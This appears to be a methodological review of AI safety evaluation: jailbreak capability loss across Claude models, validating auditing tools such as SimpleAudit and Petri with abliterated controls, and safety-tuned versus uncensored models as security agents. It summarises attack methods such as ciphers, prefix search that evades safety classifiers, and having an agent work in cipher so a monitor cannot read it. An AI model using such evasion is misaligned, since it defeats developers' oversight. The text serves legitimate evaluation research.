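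Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that counting attempts exaggerates the danger. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, starts with responses that HarmBench's judge counted as successes and checks whether they would work. It runs code in an isolated environment and compares factual claims with reference answers from experts. In one example, HarmBench's judge counted a precise but wrong figure, given in reply to a question about making a weapon, as a success, but BabyBLUE did not. The fact-checker is itself an uncensored model, because ordinary models tend to avoid dangerous material even when asked to check it.

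Whether to count attempts or only answers that work depends on what the testers want to know. A developer checking whether safety training held should count attempts, because a later model may succeed where this one fails. Someone estimating the harm people could do with today's model needs to know whether the answers work. In practice, the two kinds of judge can give similar results. On the responses that people rated for StrongREJECT, HarmBench's judge and StrongREJECT's own judge both overestimated success by only 0.01 on average.

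When testers count attempts, they are less likely to notice that the control model can't do the task. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that some models with their refusals removed respond as if they are complying whether or not they can do what was asked. Testers should therefore check the control's ability separately.

### The 2026 retest on stronger models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic tested whether attacks still reduce ability this much in newer models. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also tested Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it answers. Nineteen attacks used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play and injected instructions. Most of the 28 attacks came from people who had been attacking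 deployed safeguards, rather than from academic papers.

The researchers took their questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. So they mostly repeated the test of GPT-4o on harmless questions rather than the Dolphin experiment. To imitate a determined attacker, they tried ten ways of prompting for the answer with each attack and kept the best result. They measured the baseline the same way, without an attack.

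The averages below cover all five benchmarks. The study's accuracy figures for each benchmark give the averages for every model.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average share of accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11.4% |
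| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84% | 76% | 7.7% |

The loss shrinks steadily as the models get stronger. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored higher under attack than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack on every benchmark. Nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's loss came from one benchmark on planning DNA cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four benchmarks it lost an average of about 3.5%.

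Better decoding explains much of the improvement. The researchers read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. Attacks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly for every model from Sonnet 4 upwards.

Guessing hides some of the weaker models' losses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, Haiku 4.5 fell from 65% to 39%, a loss of about 40%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Haiku lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over chance. For Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, measuring the loss relative to chance raises it only from 5.5% to 7.6%. The difference between weak and strong models may therefore be larger than the averages show.

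The multiple-choice format may also make the losses look smaller than they would be in a real attack. In half of the prompting methods, the model first reasoned about the disguised question and then got the answer options in plain text, so a model that had decoded only part of the question could still recognise the right option. Somebody who wants help with a weapon has no options to offer and needs the model to write the whole answer.

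### How much of the 2024 finding survives

Souly and colleagues concluded that "jailbreaks generally harm model capabilities". That still holds for Haiku 4.5, but most of the effect has gone for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, at least when it answers single questions. The Claude results also contradict Nikolić and colleagues' finding that more capable models did not lose a smaller share of their accuracy. But all 28 attacks in the 2026 study were fixed templates, so it did not retest rewriting by another model, which had caused the 92% loss in maths.

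The trade-off between getting past safeguards and keeping ability still holds for some attacks, but not all. Zhu and colleagues also used 25 harmful prompts to measure how often the attacks evaded Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous biology. Some complex ciphers got past the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack, which searches for text to put in front of the request, got past them 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. An attacker needs only one attack like that, so the researchers advise developers not to rely on attacks reducing a model's ability when they argue that it is safe to release.

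Attacks may lower performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an AI agent 30 open-ended biology tasks that required using tools and delegating work to other agents. The agent ran on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so this part of the study is the closest to the Dolphin experiment. Nine attacks lowered the agent's score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions. Individual attacks lowered it by about 2% to 76%.

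That 40% is hard to interpret. The researchers told the agent to keep working in cipher so that a monitor could not read its work, but it often slipped back into plain text. It might have done worse if it had stayed in cipher throughout, though a more skilful attacker might have lost less.

All the models in the study are Anthropic's, and nobody knows whether losses on harmless questions match those on harmful ones. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for comparisons of a strong safety-tuned model with a weak uncensored one. Suppose the uncensored control loses 33% of its ability under attack, as Haiku 4.5 did, and the safety-tuned model loses 8%, as Opus 4.6 did with extended thinking. Testers who assume equal losses would overestimate the share of requests that the safety-tuned model was willing to answer by nearly two fifths.

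## Checking a scoring tool on safety-tuned and uncensored versions of one model

Souly and colleagues could compare their judge with human ratings, and Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. A Norwegian public agency choosing between two language models may have neither. Gautam and colleagues point out that a collection of 24 Norwegian test sets has no safety component, and that a safety benchmark in twelve languages leaves out Norwegian. The agency can still use a tool to score the two models, but it has no labelled answers to check the scores against.

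Gautam and colleagues used uncensored models to check a tool of this kind, their own SimpleAudit. It uses three language models. The auditor holds a conversation with the model under test, called the target, and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour. The judge then reads the transcript and gives it a rating $s_i$ from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, the safest outcome. For $N$ scenarios,

$$\text{Score}=\frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i .$$

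A higher score means a safer model, the reverse of an ASR. The average can hide severe failures. A model rated 3 on all eight scenarios scores 75, the same as a model rated 4 on six and 0 on two. SimpleAudit therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios rated 0.

The researchers set three requirements for a scoring tool. Its scores must distinguish a safety-tuned model from an uncensored version of the same model, depend more on the target than on the auditor or the judge, and change little when testers repeat the run.

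The test of SimpleAudit used three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each size came in a safety-tuned version and an abliterated version that a third party had published. The auditors and judges were also Qwen3.5 models, with up to 122 billion parameters, and were never smaller than the target model. Every combination of target, auditor and judge ran the same eight scenarios on Norwegian safety and law ten times each.

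### Separating the two versions

Gautam and colleagues measured separation with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the safety-tuned model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. A value of 1 means that every safety-tuned run scored higher than every abliterated run, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

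Suppose three safety-tuned runs score 70, 60 and 40, and three abliterated runs score 45, 20 and 10. Pairing each safety-tuned run with each abliterated run gives nine pairs. The runs that scored 70 and 60 are each higher than all three abliterated runs, and the run that scored 40 is higher than two of them. The safety-tuned run therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

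Ten runs of each version give 100 pairs. In the main setting, where the 122-billion-parameter model was both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00. It was at least 0.89 in every setting whose auditor and judge the researchers considered reliable.

| Judge | Auditor | 4B target | 9B target | 35B target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 122B | 122B | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 122B | 35B | 0.955 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
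| 35B | 35B | 0.970 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 35B | 122B | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.995 |

The researchers calculated each value within one model size. If they had pooled the sizes, the tool's sensitivity to how capable a model was could have affected the result.

These values come from repeated runs of three pairs of models, so they don't show how often the tool would separate other pairs. Ten runs also leave some uncertainty. The lowest value, 0.890, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.00.

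The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every safety-tuned run scored 51 and every abliterated run scored 50, the AUROC would still be 1. This helps because a judge that is equally strict with both versions can lower all the scores without changing the AUROC. But an AUROC of 1 doesn't show how large the gap between the versions is.

### How much the auditor and the judge matter

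A tool could separate the two versions and still give scores that depend mostly on who does the testing. To check this, Gautam and colleagues fitted a regression that treats each score as a sum of separate effects of the target, auditor and judge, plus leftover variation. For each of the three factors they calculated partial eta squared,

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}}+SS_{\text{leftover}}},$$

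where $SS$, the sum of squares, is the amount of variation in the scores that the regression attributes to a factor or leaves unexplained.

| Factor | All targets | Safety-tuned targets only | Abliterated targets only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The target has the largest value in every column, so SimpleAudit meets the requirement. Each value compares one factor only with the leftover variation, so the values are not shares of the total, and those in the first column add up to 1.05. If the leftover variation in that column is set to 100 units, the published values imply about 107 units for the target, 40 for the auditor and 33 for the judge. The auditor and judge together account for about two thirds as much variation as the target.

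An agency choosing between ordinary models should look at the column for safety-tuned targets. By the same calculation, the auditor and judge together account for more than four fifths as much variation there as the target does. The target still matters most, but by less than the figure of 0.86 suggests.

Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's effect cancels out when two models are compared. If a strict judge lowers the models' scores from 60 and 40 to 50 and 30, the gap is still 20 points. They did not measure how much of the effect cancels out.

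The auditor's effect does not cancel in the same way, because a stronger auditor lowers the scores of safety-tuned models but has little effect on abliterated ones, which already score near zero. The AUROC table shows that, with the 35-billion-parameter judge, changing from the 35-billion to the 122-billion-parameter auditor reduced separation at every target size.

With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the safety-tuned models' scores nearly disappeared. *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, an article from Simula, the institute behind the tool, calls this a "Goldilocks problem", because an auditor that is too weak finds nothing and one that is too strong makes every model fail. A red-teamer looking for weaknesses wants the strongest auditor available, but that auditor may be useless for choosing between two models.

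The regression does not measure this problem well because it assumes that changing the auditor moves every target's score by the same amount. When a strong auditor lowers one model's score by 25 points and another's by 5, part of the difference ends up in the unexplained variation. An agency would learn more by scoring its candidate models with two or three different auditors and checking whether the gap between the models stays the same.

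### Repeating the runs

To measure stability, Gautam and colleagues drew subsets of the ten runs and compared each subset's average with the average of all ten. For safety-tuned models, the typical difference fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. For abliterated models, the difference was below 2 points with three or more runs. They conclude that ten runs give scores stable to within about a point.

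The fall to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a nine-run subset shares nine of its runs with the average it is compared against. If $\bar x_9$ is the average of nine different runs, $\bar x_{10}$ the average of all ten and $x$ the run left out, then

$$\bar x_9-\bar x_{10}=\frac{\bar x_{10}-x}{9}.$$

The difference for nine runs must therefore be one ninth of the difference for a single run, or 0.9 points (8.3 / 9). A much noisier tool would show the same ninefold fall, so the informative figure is the 8.3 points for a single run, which is an average over individual scenarios.

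The researchers' later comparison of ordinary models gives a better idea of the error in a total score. On 36 scenarios, the scores of the two largest models varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The average of ten runs has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.6 points, and the gap between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points. SimpleAudit can still detect a gap of 10 points, but a gap of 2 points could easily be noise.

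### Severe failures that small judges missed

A judge can put models in the right order while rating every failure too mildly. The AUROC doesn't measure this, so Gautam and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the same transcripts. They counted how often a smaller judge chose one of the two mildest ratings for a failure that GPT-5 had placed in one of the two most severe categories.

The 4-billion-parameter judge did this in 44% of cases, and the 35-billion- and 122-billion-parameter judges did so in about 10%. When GPT-5 rated the transcripts again, it disagreed this badly with its own earlier ratings in 4% of cases. The researchers rejected the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models as judges and accepted the two larger ones.

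A miss rate of 44% would make the critical rate nearly useless. The measured gap between two models would also be wrong if the judge missed more failures in one than in the other. The 10% figure is more reassuring, but it measures agreement with GPT-5, and no person rated the transcripts. If GPT-5 and the smaller judges all overlook the same kind of failure, such as advice that contradicts Norwegian law, they will agree and all be wrong. Gautam and colleagues say a next step is to compare the judges with human judgement.

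### The same check on Petri

Gautam and colleagues applied the three requirements to Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, because the requirements would be of little use if every tool met them. Petri's auditor can use tools as well as talk to the target, and its judge rates each transcript on 38 dimensions, most of which cover particular kinds of behaviour. Anthropic designed Petri to find problems for people to review, so it has no single safety score. The researchers ran it with the same scenarios and local models and checked three of the dimensions.

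A dimension called "concerning" met every requirement. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 in all twelve combinations of target size, auditor and judge. Its scores were stable across reruns and depended more on the target than on any other factor. Luck is very unlikely to explain twelve near-perfect separations, even with 38 dimensions tested.

The dimension for unprompted bizarre behaviour did not reliably separate the safety-tuned and abliterated versions, even though its scores were highly sensitive to the target model. Partial eta squared was about 0.5 for the target and less than 0.03 for the auditor and the judge. The AUROC was 0.83 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.39 for the 9-billion one and 0.54 for the 35-billion one. Ratings varied with the size of the model rather than with whether its refusals had been removed. The confidence interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.18 to 0.64, so the value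 is compatible with guessing and does not establish that the abliterated version behaved less strangely.

Without the uncensored models, this dimension could have been mistaken for a good safety measure. Its scores were repeatable and depended mainly on the model under test, and checking the other two requirements would not have shown that the scores had little to do with safety.

A third dimension, "admirable", failed for a different reason. The evidence doesn't show that the target matters most. The judge's partial eta squared was 0.26 and the target's was 0.20, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the judge may not matter more than the target either.

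The researchers also looked more briefly at all 38 dimensions. Thirteen never registered anything, and another eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts. A dimension that always gives the same rating is perfectly stable, so checking a measure's stability is only worthwhile after showing that it responds to something.

### Measures that could pass for the wrong reason

Some of Petri's dimensions failed the check, but "needs attention" met all three requirements, even though Petri's designers had included it as a distractor rather than a safety measure.

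A simpler tool, such as a script that searches each transcript for refusals and awards points for them, would probably pass too. Abliteration removes refusals, so the script should separate the two versions easily. Its scores would depend mostly on the target and vary little between runs. But it would give the highest score to a model that refused even harmless requests, such as telling a resident when the local clinic opens. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast tests only differences due to refusal training. They suggest trying the check on deliberately bad scoring tools, and a refusal counter would be a good one to start with.

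This weakness comes from the choice of control. A safety-tuned model can fail a Norwegian resident by inventing a legal deadline or missing signs of a medical emergency, and neither failure has much to do with refusing. An abliterated model differs from its original mainly in how often it refuses, so a tool's ability to tell the two apart shows little about whether it would detect a wrong deadline. If the editing also damaged the model in other ways, the tool could tell the versions apart by detecting that damage.

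The evidence is also narrow. Gautam and colleagues used a single pack of eight scenarios, because measuring the effect of changing the pack would have taken far more runs than they could carry out. Every target, auditor and judge in the check came from the Qwen3.5 family, so it could not show whether a Qwen judge scores Qwen models more generously than others. That possible bias matters for a separate comparison with a Qwen judge, in which Qwen models scored 77% to 91% on a set of English scenarios about following instructions, while Google's Gemma 3 models scored 3% to 20%. The Qwen models may really be better at this, but the researchers warn that another judge could change the scores.

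The researchers were also checking their own tool. Simula's *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the download page for SimpleAudit, lists Simula and SimulaMet as its developers, in collaboration with the Norwegian Directorate of Health. The researchers who ran the validation study work at the same institutions, and they chose the scenarios, models and passing limits. They have published the transcripts and analysis code, so other people can recalculate the results or judge the same conversations again. A stronger test would be for an outside group to write new scenarios and choose a different model family.

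### Why separating extremes is not enough

Gautam and colleagues claim only that SimpleAudit responds to the target's behavior, not that it measures real-world safety. Even that claim needs care, because a tool that responds to the complete loss of refusals may not respond to the much smaller difference between two safety-tuned models.

Medical researchers call the equivalent problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test is most likely to misclassify people who are close to the line between having the disease and not having it. A study that compares very sick people with very healthy ones includes few people near that line.

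They give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are either clearly pregnant or are friends and relatives who probably are not. The test would look less accurate in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

In another of their examples, with invented numbers, a study evaluates a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the other patients. In the general population, it detects only 72% of infections and clears 92% of people without one. If one patient in ten has an infection, a doctor who relies on the study would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, when the real chance would be 50%.

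The effect can also be large in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a 2021 methods review, cites an analysis of 184 studies. Those that recruited patients and healthy controls separately overestimated performance about threefold, measured by the odds ratio. The review gives a similar warning about tests of medical AI.

Nearly any competent tool should be able to tell the safety-tuned and abliterated Qwen models apart. An agency is usually choosing between two safety-tuned models that both refuse obvious requests and occasionally make mistakes. SimpleAudit's AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 is good evidence that the tool isn't broken, but very little evidence of how often it would rank those two models correctly.

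Gautam and colleagues also compared ordinary models, for which they did not know the right answer. They ran the Norwegian model Borealis and Gemma 3 ten times each on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The standard errors below come from the spread they report between runs.

| Model size | Borealis | Gemma 3 | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
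| 4B | 27.9 | 13.7 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| 12B | 42.3 | 35.3 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 27B | 43.7 | 37.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

The gaps at the three larger sizes are too big for variation between runs to explain. But the standard errors only reflect variation between runs that used the same scenarios, auditor and judge. The comparison used a single auditor, so it doesn't show whether Borealis would keep its lead with a different auditor. No human ratings show whether Borealis was actually safer.

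The lead also varied by topic, with Borealis ahead in healthcare and public services but nearly level with Gemma on scenarios about the Norwegian language. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis's average for those language scenarios was 1.6 points higher than Gemma's, but its critical rate was also 3.8 points higher, so an agency could choose either model depending on which number it looked at. If there were eight language scenarios, as in the safety pack, the difference in critical rate would be only three conversations out of 80.

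*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct check on whether a benchmark can distinguish between ordinary models. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for each model's ASR and defines separability as the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. HarmBench's separability was 75.6% across ten models.

Zhang and colleagues' results show something like the Goldilocks problem, because the prompt set with the higher ASR separated fewer pairs. That set contained the prompts that had worked on the most models. Its average ASR was 81.8%, and it separated 71.1% of the pairs. Another set, which spread the prompts evenly over the harmful goals, had an ASR of 73.3% and separated 84.4%.

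Separability shows that a benchmark finds differences between models, but not that those differences are real. A judge that consistently mistakes one model's polite style for compliance would produce narrow, well-separated intervals but rank the models incorrectly. Testing a ranking requires models whose correct order is already known and whose differences are small.

### Intermediate controls

One way to get such models is to mix the two that testers already have. A simple program can pass a fixed share of conversations to the uncensored model and the rest to the safety-tuned one, much as CDC diluted its samples to find the point at which its test began to miss the virus. If the safety-tuned model scores $S_0$, the uncensored model scores $S_1$, and a share $p$ of the conversations goes to the uncensored model, the expected score is

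$$S(p)=(1-p)S_0+pS_1 .$$

The testers then know both the correct order and how large each gap should be. Suppose the safety-tuned model scores 60 and the uncensored one 10, and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The probability that a safety-tuned run beats a run of the mixture is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_0-S(p)}{5\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For averages of ten runs, the standard deviation falls from 5 to about 1.6.

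| Share of conversations given to the uncensored model | Expected gap in points | AUROC, single runs | AUROC, averages of ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A tool with these invented scores would pass the original check perfectly. With ten runs, it could also reliably detect a model that fails completely in one conversation out of ten, but it would do little better than guessing if the model failed in one out of fifty. An agency could use such a table to decide how many runs it needs, or when two models' scores are too close to rank.

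Mixing produces rare but blatant failures, so it doesn't show whether a tool detects milder failures, such as partial answers.

Developers could add models saved partway through safety training, which may be more likely to produce mild failures. How these copies rank by safety is less certain, because a later copy is not always safer on every topic and may also be more capable. People would therefore have to rate a sample of the answers before using these copies as controls.

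Research on drug tests supports the use of graded controls. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (2013) reviews research on whether trained police examiners can recognise people who have taken drugs. In one laboratory study, examiners were less accurate at the lower dose of every drug given at more than one dose. The study highlighted results from doses three and six times the usual prescription, but those results alone would overstate how well examiners could recognise someone who had taken a normal dose.

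Some controls should vary something other than the number of refusals. Testers could score the program that always refuses alongside a set of helpful, correct and safe answers. If the tool scores the program higher on ordinary questions about public services, it is rewarding refusals. Testers could also run the safety-tuned model twice under different names to see how large a difference in scores the tool reports when the model is the same.

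The judge can be tested separately, with far less work than building a full Norwegian safety benchmark. Experts could write or collect perhaps a hundred transcripts, ranging from correct advice through small legal errors to dangerous instructions, and rate each one before the judge scores it. This would cover harmful mistakes unrelated to refusal, but it would not test the auditor, which might never elicit those mistakes in a real conversation.

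## Four model pairs tested as software security agents

A language model that works as an agent reads files, runs commands and decides what to do next, often over many turns. It can fail at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four safety-tuned models with their uncensored versions as agents on legitimate security tasks. In each task, the agent worked inside a sandbox (an isolated workspace) and had to find, check or report a security flaw that the researchers had planted in a small piece of code.

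This experiment counts completed defensive tasks, so its success rate is not an attack success rate (ASR). But in red-team evaluations, too, an agent has to call its tools in the right format, find the right file and produce something that passes a check. A failure at any of these steps lowers the score in both kinds of test, but in a red-team test the lower score makes the model look safer.

The largest safety-tuned model succeeded in 1 of 150 runs and its uncensored version in 21 of 150. Given the experiment's other measurements, a red-teamer would not have been justified in reporting from these results that safety training prevented 95% of successful attacks, even if the tasks had been harmful.

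### The experiment

The 30 security tasks came in five classes of six:

- **Localisation:** name the file, the function and the cause of a flaw.
- **Reachability:** check whether a running program can ever reach the flawed code.
- **Proof of trigger:** produce redacted evidence that the flaw can be set off in the sandbox.
- **Patch verification:** confirm that a corrected version blocks the same trigger.
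- **Report writing:** describe the flaw's impact, the evidence for it and the remedy.

Two of the pairs were Gemma 4 models from Google, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. The others were Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The uncensored Gemma models came from a third party that advertises reduced refusals, and the uncensored Qwen and Llama models were abliterated. Each model attempted every task five times with different random seeds, making 150 runs per model. The safety-tuned 31B model did another 150 runs with a prompt describing the work as authorised and 150 more with a jailbreak prompt, which brought the total across all models to 1,500.

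Both models in a pair used the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The harness read the model's actions as structured text, carried out the permitted ones and returned the results until the model submitted a final report or ran out of budget. Fixed rules decided whether a run had succeeded. The harness also logged refusals, actions that the model held back, and unsafe actions such as trying to leave the sandbox.

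Because few runs succeeded, David and Gervais also gave partial credit through a "grounding" score from 0 to 5. An agent earned one point for reading the expected file. The other four points were for naming that file, the relevant function or other symbol, the type of flaw, and a piece of evidence from the code in its report. The software awarded these points by searching for expected words, so the score measures whether the agent found the right material rather than how well it reasoned.

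### Results for the four pairs

| Model pair | Successes, safety-tuned | Successes, uncensored | Grounding, safety-tuned | Grounding, uncensored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 2.80 | 0.21 |

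The uncensored version did better in both Gemma pairs and worse in the other two. A team testing only Gemma might have concluded that safety training makes models worse at security work, and a team testing only Llama the opposite. David and Gervais did not pool the pairs in their statistical tests, because the models differ in family and size and their uncensored versions have different origins.

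No Gemma model, uncensored or not, succeeded at proof of trigger or patch verification. The experiment therefore had no working positive control for those tasks, and the safety-tuned models' zeros could reflect either refusal or inability. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because David and Gervais expected safety training to interfere most with tasks that involve building or validating something, and proof of trigger is the clearest example.

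### McNemar's test on the 31B pair

David and Gervais compared the two 31B models by matching each run of one with the other's run on the same task and seed. The 150 matched pairs divide as follows.

| | Uncensored model succeeded | Uncensored model failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-tuned model succeeded | 0 | 1 |
| Safety-tuned model failed | 21 | 128 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, those in which one model succeeded and the other failed. The 128 pairs in which both failed don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ discordant pairs in favour of one model and $c$ in favour of the other, the exact version of the test, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set it out, gives

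$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

This is the probability that equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction. For 21 pairs against 1,

$$p=\frac{2\,(1+22)}{2^{22}}=\frac{46}{4{,}194{,}304}\approx 0.000011,$$

which is the value that David and Gervais report. It also confirms the zero in the table. If the uncensored model had succeeded on the same task and seed as the safety-tuned model's one success, the split would have been 20 to 0, with a p-value of about 0.000002.

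The 26B pair split 16 to 0, for a p-value of 0.00003. Chance could easily produce the Qwen result, which has a reported p-value of 0.18. That value fits a 7 to 2 split in favour of the safety-tuned model, with one case in which both models succeeded.

Llama's split was 5 to 0, again in favour of the safety-tuned model. The formula gives 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs, so the exact test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.031 for Llama. The choice of version would therefore decide whether the difference counts as statistically significant. However, both versions assume independence between pairs, but these pairs are not independent.

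### Why repeated runs need a task-level test

Five runs of one task differ only in their random seed. A model that finds a flaw once will probably find it again, so the five results are much closer to one result counted five times than to five independent results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they came from separate questions. Treating related questions as independent is the same mistake, and in one reading test he found that correcting for it made the standard error about three times as large.

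One of the experiment's sets of ordinary coding tasks consisted of eight small repair tasks. The uncensored 31B model succeeded in 15 of 40 runs on these tasks, and the safety-tuned model succeeded in none. McNemar's test on the individual runs would give a p-value of $2/2^{15}$, or about 0.00006.

David and Gervais instead tested the difference at the task level. They subtracted the safety-tuned model's success rate from the uncensored model's on each task. If the models were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test flips the signs in many combinations and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. For the eight repair tasks, $p$ was 0.25.

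That p-value also shows how the successes were distributed. The safety-tuned model never succeeded, so no difference was negative, and the only sign combinations that match the size of the real average are those that make the non-zero differences all positive or all negative. With $k$ non-zero differences, the p-value is $2/2^k$, so 0.25 means $k=3$. The uncensored model succeeded in 15 of its 40 runs (37.5%), so it must have solved three tasks in all five runs and the other five tasks in none. The extra runs therefore added almost nothing to the comparison. The standard error of the success rate is about 8 points if the 40 runs are treated as independent, but about 18 if the eight tasks are treated as the sample.

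The Gemma security results also look weaker by this method, although they remain below 0.05:

| Pair | p-value, run by run | p-value, task by task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000011 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.00003 | 0.032 |

The task-level value for the 26B pair is very close to $2/2^6$, which suggests that all 16 of its successes came from six tasks.

Other studies of agents handle repeated runs in similar ways. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) runs each task three times and counts it as passed if at least two runs succeed, before applying McNemar's test. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) treats each of its 15 tasks as the unit of analysis for the same reason. Because a model tends to pass or fail very similar tasks together, *FDE-Bench* (2026) groups its tasks into 14 families and flips the sign of a whole family at once.

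More seeds would not have helped David and Gervais much. In an example where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, Miller calculates that repeating each question can remove at most two thirds of the variance in a score. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

### Ordinary coding tasks as a second control

The uncensored Gemma models did better at security work, but the security runs alone cannot show whether safety training is the reason. David and Gervais therefore gave all eight models ordinary programming work in the same harness, for another 800 runs. One set had 12 tasks, such as finding a mistake in a branch condition or explaining why a test failed. The other had the eight repair tasks, modelled on two standard programming benchmarks. The table gives the safety-tuned model's success rate first, then the uncensored model's.

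| Model pair | Security tasks | 12 ordinary tasks | 8 repair tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% / 14.0% | 0.0% / 40.0% | 0.0% / 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% / 10.7% | 0.0% / 51.7% | 0.0% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Epidemiologists use controls of this kind to find out whether something other than the treatment explains a difference between two groups. They repeat the analysis with a different outcome. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment must not cause this outcome, and the outcome must be open to the same biases as the one under study.

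Ordinary coding meets both conditions reasonably well. Training a model to refuse harmful requests should not directly stop it from fixing a faulty cache. But if the two versions differ in how well they use tools or follow the required format, that will affect ordinary coding as much as security work. A gap on the ordinary tasks therefore suggests a difference of this kind.

For the 31B pair, the gap was 40 points on one ordinary set, 37.5 on the other, and 13.3 on the security tasks. These gaps are only roughly comparable because the sets differ in difficulty. The security gap is smaller partly because no Gemma model solved 12 of the 30 tasks. On the other 18, the uncensored model succeeded in 21 of 90 runs and the safety-tuned model in 1 of 90. That is a gap of about 22 points, still well below the gap on either ordinary set.

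David and Gervais recorded no refusals or withheld actions in the 31B models' 600 security runs either. In one failed run, the safety-tuned model opened the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function. The uncensored model named the right one. Across all the security tasks, the uncensored model named the expected function or other symbol in 81% of its reports, compared with 41% for the safety-tuned model.

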